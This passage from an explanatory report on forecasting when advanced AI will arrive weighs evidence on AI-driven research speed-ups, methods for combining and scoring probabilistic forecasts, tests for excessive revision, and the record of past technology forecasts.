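If AI did cause most of the doubling, Anthropic's researchers must be working much faster than before, and Cotra estimates how much faster. If software and training compute normally each contribute half of progress, and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, and the number of experiments stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour speedup needed by now may be about 10x.

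Anthropic's employees have reported about that much uplift. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported uplift had reached 12x. Cotra found the match surprisingly good. But the polls support a true uplift of 10x only if employees would have reported a much lower number had it been, say, 3x.

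There are reasons to doubt that they would. Tadepalli wrote his explainer in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He might report this as a 5x uplift, although it covers one burst of work and not his whole job. He also suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages high answers, since few who say "12x" would say they were 1,100% more productive.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds. Reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

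Another approach is to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In a survey at OpenAI that Tadepalli cites, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed-up of s makes up for losing a share c of the computing power when

s^0.55 × (1 − c)^0.45 = 1.

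Being willing to give up 30% of computing power for experiments to keep AI therefore implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. Tadepalli's explainer had used 7x to account for METR's result. By the same formula, researchers with a 7x speed-up should prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. With a speed-up of about 1.3x, overall progress would be only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

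The comparison between 7x and 1.3x is not quite fair. OpenAI's question left out whatever GPT-5.2 already added, so the answers understate the total uplift from AI. They also describe a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher than 1.3x.

A randomised pilot suggests that the step from one model to a newer one can be larger than that. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, which many programmers had refused to do in an earlier trial. That trial had two further problems, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker,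 Rush and colleagues, 2026). METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The pilot covers only one task, which has a clear measure of success, so the figure for research as a whole may be lower. None of these sources gives a reliable value for the total uplift at Anthropic, but only the employees' own reports, the weakest evidence here, come close to the 10x that Cotra's calculation requires. Kwa's earlier central estimate for Anthropic's researchers was 2.5x. Either uplift has grown very quickly since then, or something besides AI explains much of the acceleration.

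### From AI research to other work

Tadepalli also objects to using METR's findings to forecast the AI Futures Project's later milestone, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. Many people who think such an AI is far off accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They expect the step from there to the later milestone to be slow, for example because developers will need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. METR did not study that step, so its results shouldn't change anyone's view of how long it will take.

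A finding about one milestone can change the forecast for a later one. Suppose METR's assessment raises a person's probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. If they think there is a 50% chance that it would lead to an AI that outperforms all experts before 2028, their probability for the second milestone rises from 10% to 30%. For someone who puts that chance at only 10%, it rises from 2% to 6%. Both probabilities triple, but the first person's is still five times the second's, and evidence about AI research alone will not change that ratio.

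### Comparing the evidence

People debating METR's assessment judge each piece of evidence by how directly it bears on the forecast, what else could have produced it, how well it was measured, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Rival explanation | Measurement | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test scores | Progress on well-specified tasks | A jump, or more experiments | 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on method | Partial, from a published graph |
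| The 80% guess | AI's share of the acceleration | More experiments | Expert judgement | Very limited, as the reasons are redacted |
| Anthropic's staff polls | Researchers' own speed | Enthusiasm, or the wording | Informal | Very limited |
| OpenAI's trade-off survey | Value of newer AI over GPT-5.2 | Difficulty of imagining the trade | Hypothetical choices | Others could ask the same questions |
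| METR's pilot | Speed on one research task | Few, thanks to random assignment | Timed work | Others could repeat it |

The 80% guess is among the hardest to check, and it matters most to the AI Futures Project's revision because it turns a measured acceleration into one that AI can continue to drive. The pilot is the easiest to check, but it covers only a small part of what researchers do.

### Evidence that few people have seen

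The rise from 20% to 71% in the illustration assumed that the finding was certainly true. Someone who is unsure can use a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If q is the probability that the finding is true, the new credence in the fast hypothesis is

q × C(fast | finding true) + (1 − q) × C(fast | finding false).

Credence in the fast hypothesis is 71% if the finding is true and 14% if it is false. The 14% is a little below the original 20% because something the fast hypothesis made fairly likely did not happen. For a person who is 70% sure of the finding, the overall credence is 0.7 × 71% + 0.3 × 14%, or 54%. If they are only 50% sure, it is 42%.

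The 70% has to reflect how surprising the finding was. Before the report, this person gave the finding a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 11%. To become 70% sure, they must think the report was about 18 times as likely to appear if the finding is true as if it is false. That would be reasonable if, for example, METR would reach this conclusion 90% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false.

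Whether 5% is low enough or too low depends on how far the reader trusts METR. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which counts in its favour. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

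On the other hand, METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A company that controls the data can influence the conclusion even if everyone is honest, and nothing here suggests that METR misreported what it saw. Another team also cannot repeat the analysis the way other laboratories repeated NIST's measurements.

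### Moving in both directions

Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people changed their forecasts so asymmetrically. Probability theory limits how asymmetric the changes can be. A person's credence before a result comes in must equal the average of the credences they might have afterward, weighted by how likely each one is. In the illustration, there was an 11% chance of rising to 71% and an 89% chance of falling to 14%, which averages to 20%. Someone who would become much more confident on learning that AI had sped up progress by 1.7x should become slightly less confident on learning that it had not.

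When a finding is rare, it is therefore normal for a forecast to move a lot if the finding appears and a little the other way if it doesn't. Skipping the small moves would be a mistake. Tadepalli gives a possible example of evidence for a small move. Google DeepMind's latest public models have largely caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. This would be somewhat surprising if AI's help with research now decided which company leads. Tadepalli accepts that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may not have closed, so the evidence is weak, but it should still move a forecast slightly towards later dates.

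How much a forecaster should have changed their forecast in November also depends on what they had already taken into account. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's assessment because he had made major ones earlier. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x alongside its Opus 5.5 model, and anyone who had already adjusted to that figure had less to learn from METR's. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many other people's reactions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. To the extent that these people were responding to METR's assessment, a forecaster who changes their forecast again after each reaction counts the same evidence several times.

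## Combining evidence and choosing how wide to be

Someone planning around a technology may have several forecasts of its arrival, from different people or methods, but needs a single distribution. The same forecasts can produce a wide or narrow distribution, depending on how the planner combines them.

### Averaging forecasts

Suppose one forecaster's median wait for a technology is 3 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 6 years. Another's median is 12 years, with a range of 6 to 24. Both use lognormal distributions.

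A weighted mixture averages the two probabilities for each date:

P(t) = w P₁(t) + (1 − w) P₂(t),

where w is the weight on the first forecaster. Another method averages the odds, p/(1 − p), by taking their geometric mean at each date. It is also possible to multiply the two bell curves together on a logarithmic scale, much as physicists combine independent measurements of a half-life. With equal weights, the results are:

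| Forecast | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecaster | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Later forecaster | 6 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| Mixture | 1.9 years | 6 years | 18.9 years |
| Averaged odds | 3.3 years | 6 years | 10.8 years |
| Multiplied curves | 3.7 years | 6 years | 9.8 years |

The mixture is much wider than either forecast because it includes the gap between the forecasters as well as each one's own uncertainty. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a range that is narrower, as a ratio, than either forecaster's own, because a forecaster who is nearly certain pulls the result strongly toward their view. For arrival within 3.3 years, the earlier forecaster gives a probability of 58% and the later one 0.9%. Averaging the probabilities gives 29%, while averaging the odds gives 10%.

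The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters less when no forecaster is close to certain. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a probability of just under 90% that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, Halstead gave 60%, and Lifland gave 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives about 66%, and averaging their odds gives about 69%.

A mixture makes sense when a planner thinks one of the forecasts is right but doesn't know which, as with the two asteroid rates. If each forecaster has separate evidence, it makes sense to multiply. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a different finding with a Bayes factor of 4. Both end up at 80%, but someone who knew both findings would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If they had seen the same finding, the right answer would be 80%. Both kinds of averaging give 80% in either case, which is too close to 50% when the evidence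 is separate.

In the table's example, multiplying is hard to defend because it puts 80% of the probability between 3.7 and 9.8 years, a range to which each forecaster gave only about 34%. When two forecasts are this far apart, at least one is probably wrong, and the mixture allows for that.

### Evidence with a common source

An experiment with language models shows how much harm it can do to treat evidence from the same source as independent. In *LEAP* (unrelated to the expert panel of the same name), Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model read each piece of evidence separately and estimate how strongly it supported each possible answer. A formula then combined these estimates with a base rate. Before this step, the system grouped items from the same source, such as several web pages quoting one report, and kept only one from each group.

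Chen and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the system's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right. Multiplying evidence together gave an error of 0.088 when the system grouped evidence to allow for shared sources. Without grouping, the error rose to 0.158, which they attribute to counting the same evidence more than once. Averaging probabilities gave 0.112. The longest forecasts in the analysis covered only 60 days, and forecasts of AGI may depend even more on shared sources.

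Kokotajlo faced the same problem in August 2026, when he forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He was struck that the three methods independently gave almost the same answer, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign".

The methods were only partly independent. Each used a different trend to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to count as an Automated Coder. The rest of the calculation, including the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on AI research, came from the same model. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. He says he guessed them without working out what dates they implied, but the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift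 model before he set his own uplift inputs.

If three methods have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the reduction is only 11%. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is probably high because the methods share a model and an author. Their agreement makes it less likely that one badly chosen threshold has distorted the forecast, which is useful because the thresholds are mostly guesses. It does not protect against an error in the part of the model that all three methods use.

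Kokotajlo cited a fourth comparison, with the AI 2027 scenario. AI progress had been running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario and use uplift as one measure of its pace, so this comparison overlaps with the other methods too.

The speed-up that surprised the group in November comes from the part of the model that all three methods share, so the group could not have foreseen it by checking whether the methods agreed.

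### Allowing for a wrong model

A forecaster can allow for errors in a model by treating it as one member of a mixture. If w is the probability that the model is badly wrong, then

P = (1 − w) × P(model) + w × P(if the model is wrong).

Halstead lowered the probability that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These cuts would fit a 25% probability that the model is wrong, if arrival in that case is 30% likely by 2030 and 50% likely by 2035. They would fit equally well with a 50% probability that the model is wrong, if arrival in that case is 50% likely by 2030 and 70% likely by 2035. Rather than calculate the cuts this way, Halstead listed specific concerns, such as AI's unreliable judgement becoming the main obstacle, and added that unknown problems should make the median later.

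Lifland was already making a similar allowance in April 2025. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, two or three years later than the AI 2027 model's, because he thought the model might be mistaken or incomplete. Later corrections delayed the model's date by a similar amount. In August 2026 he again made his forecast later than the model's, but by less, because the new model had been tested more. Kokotajlo instead made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's and a month earlier.

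Unknown errors in a model can make its forecast too late as well as too early. The first AI 2027 model predicted progress that was too fast by its authors' later standards, while METR's findings suggest that its successor predicted progress that was too slow. A forecaster who doesn't know which way a model is wrong should widen the distribution in both directions, which raises the probability of very early dates as well as late ones. Moving the whole forecast later requires a reason to think that this kind of model tends to predict dates that are too early.

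### Probability and weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but Keynes held that it always adds weight. The philosopher James Joyce says in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that credences based on more evidence are usually more resilient.

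Weight, the amount of evidence behind a forecast, is easy to confuse with the width of its distribution. The 80% range for when an iodine-131 atom will decay runs from 1.2 to 26.6 days, a factor of 22, yet it rests on so much evidence that further measurement would not noticeably change it. Kokotajlo's August range for the Automated Coder covered only about three years, from January 2027 to April 2030, but his forecasts were much less resilient, as shown by his revisions after METR's assessment three months later.

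Some credences can change without new evidence. In the comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. When he checked his numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland on two milestones. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection", which readers could not have known from his first answer alone.

A year of new data should make a forecaster less uncertain on average, but in a particular case it can make them more uncertain. The AI Futures Project, for example, told a reader that its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive could easily grow over the next year. If progress looked slower than expected, the probability would spread over many later years, when computing power and research staff are also expected to grow more slowly.

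### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports the probability of a finding separately from the strength of the evidence behind it. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors also rate their confidence on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far different lines of evidence agree.

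The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change applies both scales to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. A policymaker can infer that new research is more likely to move the upper end.

Arrival dates could use the same format. In August, the three forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the following dates for the Automated Coder:

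| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, while their 90% dates are 40 years apart. The early dates depend mostly on what AI can do now, which people can partly measure, but the late ones depend on guesses about obstacles that nobody has met yet. A summary in the IPCC's style might give early 2027 as the 10% date with medium confidence, and 2050 as the 90% date with low confidence. Confidence in the early date should probably be no higher than medium, because the forecasters are colleagues who use the same model.

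Halstead's 60% already includes his doubts about the model, so a reader who cut it to 50% because it was labelled "low confidence" would be counting those doubts twice. The label indicates how far the number might move, but not in which direction.

### Ord's case for broad distributions

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by adopting a broad distribution. He argues that anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree with them understand the question better. These people also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

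Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% probability of arrival by then. By US presidential term, his forecast gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later ones. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" would take it to mean three to five, so a single number badly misrepresents such a forecast.

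Ord suggests starting from a mixture of the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. His own forecast is for AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. The forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

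Ord had also mentioned AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and some readers objected that this could happen years before or after the milestone. If so, part of the forecast's width comes from not knowing which event it is about, and a clearer definition would remove that part. Ord answered that precise definitions have their own problems. A forecast about 99% of remote jobs, for example, depends heavily on the last few jobs, which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI is.

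Another reader agreed that distributions should be broad but thought most people should still plan for early arrival, because their work would make more difference in that case. He gave AI research a 25% chance of being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said that accounting for other experts' views makes his distribution only slightly wider and later, and that he usually publishes numbers close to his view before that adjustment. This makes his forecast more useful to anyone building a mixture, because if every expert first moved towards the others, their published forecasts would look alike and the mixture would be too narrow.

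The argument is strongest when experts have the same evidence and still disagree, because more reading won't show who is right. This seems to happen even within the AI Futures Project. In August a reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not closed as the dates got nearer, and Lifland agreed this was somewhat concerning.

But a broad distribution can still be badly wrong. A range of 3 to 100 years leaves only 10% for the first three years. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for 2027 are right, Ord's distribution gives far too little probability to the near future. Mowshowitz, who thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, draws a practical conclusion close to Ord's, that a plan is bad if it works only when AI arrives in 2027 or only when AI arrives later.

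### Testing for too much revision

Before anyone knows the outcome, a forecaster's revisions can show whether their distributions are reasonable. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare how much a credence moves with how much uncertainty falls. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the credence p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule and starts from reasonable credences, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

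To see why, suppose a credence moves from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The right-hand side averages zero, because p must equal the average of the possible values of q. If its average over many revisions is positive, the person's credences tend to move back towards 50%, which suggests that they were too extreme.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Their credence starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, their credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, their credence drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty, as it should be.

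If a forecaster goes from 50% to 30% and then to 60%, the movement is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. This much revision doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. In the coin example, movement exceeded the initial uncertainty half the time, even though nobody had made a mistake. For a single forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above 2.07 has less than a 5% probability under rational updating, and their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is about 1.31. A forecaster would have to swing between 40% and 60% at least 33 times to reach 1.31.

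The test is much more powerful with many forecasts. More than 3,000 forecasters answering nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014 moved their probabilities 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. In a large betting market on sporting events, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once the researchers removed very short-term price changes.

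Random noise from careless answers can look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to language models and notes that random noise in the stated credences adds 2σ² to the movement at each revision, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. If a forecaster's answers vary randomly by about 5 percentage points, 20 revisions add about 0.1 to the total movement. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 40% of all the movement they should make before the question is settled.

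*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. People who forecast AI progress often receive weak evidence, such as each new model's test scores. If they react the same way, they will make too many small revisions and then revise too little when something important happens.

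### The record of revised medians

The test cannot use a revised median, which is often all that forecasters publish. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no limit on how much a rational person's expected value can move unless we know something about the range of possible outcomes, and medians have a similar problem. When a forecast spreads probability thinly over many years, a small change in probability can move the median a long way. The experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI roughly a 40% probability by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so a change of five percentage points would move their median by almost four years.

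Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, get around this by tracking the probability that the outcome falls below a fixed threshold. For an arrival date, this could be the probability of arrival by 2036, with the year kept the same at every revision. If the probability starts at π, the squares of its changes should add up to π(1 − π) on average by the time the answer is known.

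The best-documented history for AI is in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists these medians for AGI:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

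Lifland also gave probabilities for 2036 of a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022, and his January 2026 median implies slightly more than 50%. Rounded to 10%, 20% and 50%, these give a movement of 0.10, while his uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25 instead of falling. This is still weak evidence of a mistake, because a rational credence of 10% can reach 50% up to one time in five. The calculation also misses some movement, because his median in April 2025 was 2031, so his probability for 2036 was probably well above 50% before it came down again.

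Before 2025, almost all the revisions were in one direction. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, including two revisions that the table leaves out. If he could have predicted that he would keep moving earlier, he should have moved further at the start. Over a similar period, according to Forethought, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. This looks like the underreaction that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found, but the forecasters were all responding to the same few surprises, so their revisions are closer to one long series than to many independent ones. Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions in November 2026 also made up for earlier failures to update, although he worries that some people overreacted.

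Other revisions had little to do with news about AI. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the group's model. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the model's replacement. The AI Futures Project says newspapers exaggerated its changes by comparing 2027, the most likely year in its old forecast, with medians from the new one.

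A median can also hide changes in the shape of a forecast. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He also saw a reasonable argument for raising his 2033 probability, because the year's steady progress made the trend easier to trust, but he decided that other evidence outweighed this argument.

The AI Futures Project now publishes whole distributions, so readers will be able to track its probabilities for fixed dates. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% adds 0.25 to that total on average by the time it is settled, so reaching 3 would take about 12 such questions, and more if AI milestones keep arriving early or late together.

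## How forecasts have fared against events

Researchers can check a forecast once the technology has arrived or a deadline has passed without it. They compare the forecaster's probabilities with how often events occur, and they measure how much probability each forecast gave to the actual outcome.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Checking this takes many settled forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts looking from hours to years ahead. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

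Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 30% of milestones arrive by their deadlines, someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones. A more useful forecaster might give half of them a 5% chance and the other half a 55% chance, and be just as well calibrated.

Scoring rules take both qualities into account. The Brier score of a forecast is

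(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the example, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.15. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Todd gave a 7% probability to AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He had in mind the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and AI proved it in November 2026. The table shows how his forecast scores, and how it would have scored if AI had failed:

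| Forecast | Brier, if solved | Log penalty, if solved | Brier, if not | Log penalty, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.86 | 2.66 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Todd scored much worse than someone who said 50%. But one bad score doesn't show that 7% was unreasonable, since about one in 14 events with that probability should happen. If Todd gave 7% to 14 such events and exactly one happened, his average Brier score would be 0.07, while someone who always said 50% would average 0.25.

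Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If a person's credence is p but they report q, they should expect a Brier score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. The rules differ most near the extremes. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.02 to the Brier score if the event happens, but it adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty. Someone who gave the event no chance at all gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

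### Scoring a distribution over dates

Todd's 7% is a probability for a single date. The LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, forecast almost the same event for three dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the Riemann proof counts, the Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16.

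The continuous ranked probability score extends this to every date on the curve. If F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by date t, and the technology arrives at date T, the score is

∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt,

where 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the arrival and 1 afterwards. The result is a length of time. For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, it is simply the size of the error, so a prediction that is five years out scores five years.

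A curve that joins the LEAP experts' medians with straight lines has a penalty of almost seven years, counting dates up to 2040. A curve that reached 50% by the end of 2027, 80% by 2030 and 95% by 2040 would have a penalty of about one year.

The logarithmic score also works for dates, but it uses only the probability given to the period when the technology arrived. The experts' line gives 2026 about 4%, for a penalty of 3.1, while the faster curve gives it 21%, for a penalty of 1.5. A near miss gets no credit, so someone who was certain of 2027 would get an infinite penalty despite being wrong by only a few weeks.

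The ranked score has its own problem with forecasts that include "never". If a curve levels off at 80% and the technology arrives, a gap of 20 percentage points remains at every later date, so the penalty grows without limit. Anyone using the score therefore has to choose a final date, and that choice affects the penalty for doubting that the technology would ever arrive.

### The surprisingly-early bias

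The Riemann proof settled LEAP's questions for 2027, 2030 and 2040 together. If AI had solved nothing, the 2040 question would have stayed open for another 14 years. Questions like these can resolve early only if the event happens, which distorts any record compiled before all the deadlines have passed.

If 1,000 milestones each have a constant hazard rate and a 40% probability of arriving within 15 years, about 66 will arrive in the first two years. A 40% forecast for each milestone would be exactly right, but after two years only the 66 that came true could be marked as settled, because the other 934 would not have reached their deadlines. Among the settled forecasts, events given a 40% probability would therefore appear to happen every time.

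Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias. He simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own random distribution of dates and a random deadline, and an ideal forecaster who knew every distribution. He checked the forecaster's calibration at ten moments. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than forecast. The probabilities matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when all the deadlines had passed.

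The same bias shows up in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled events from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the observed frequency, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. They could only have raised it, because every one of them had happened, but the size of the shift is notable when they made up 1.7% of the sample. (Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record.)

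The California earthquake forecasts have the same problem on a longer timescale. The Ridgecrest earthquakes already count as an event with a low forecast probability, while forecasts for places that have not had a large earthquake cannot be counted as correct until the 30-year period ends in 2038. Judged only by the earthquakes so far, even perfect forecasts seem too low. This bias can also hide a real error, because a forecaster who exaggerates every probability may look well calibrated.

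Lehmann's remedy is to leave out all forecasts whose deadlines have not passed, even if their outcomes are already known. Under this rule, Todd's 7% should not count towards his calibration until the end of 2027, when his forecasts of things that failed to happen can be counted too. Nobody has to wait if forecasters give a probability for each year. In the example with 1,000 milestones, the yearly probabilities imply 66 arrivals in two years, which can be compared with the actual number.

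### Older technology forecasts

Famous mistakes are poor evidence of how accurate technology forecasts usually are, because people remember them for being wrong. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A fairer test starts with a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

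In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged that fewer than half of them arrived on time, Albright reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). If "very likely" means at least 90%, as it does for the IPCC, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Albright attributes this to long, steady trends in the underlying technologies that forecasters could extrapolate.

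Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Quantitative methods, such as extending trends, gave more accurate dates than qualitative ones, and shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones. However, experts had the highest share of forecast events that eventually happened, so they seemed better at judging whether a technology would arrive than when it would.

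The best comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier expert forecasts of the costs of six technologies with actual costs in 2019. It does the same for forecasts made by applying Moore's law and Wright's law to the data available in past years. The actual cost fell within the trend-based ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges, and the trend-based medians were also closer to it.

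Forecasts based on past trends did better than experts' forecasts, but almost all the forecasts from both methods underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues think policies and markets probably changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect.

Most of the evidence on very long forecasts is about politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts generally did worse than simple statistical extrapolations. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster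 with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

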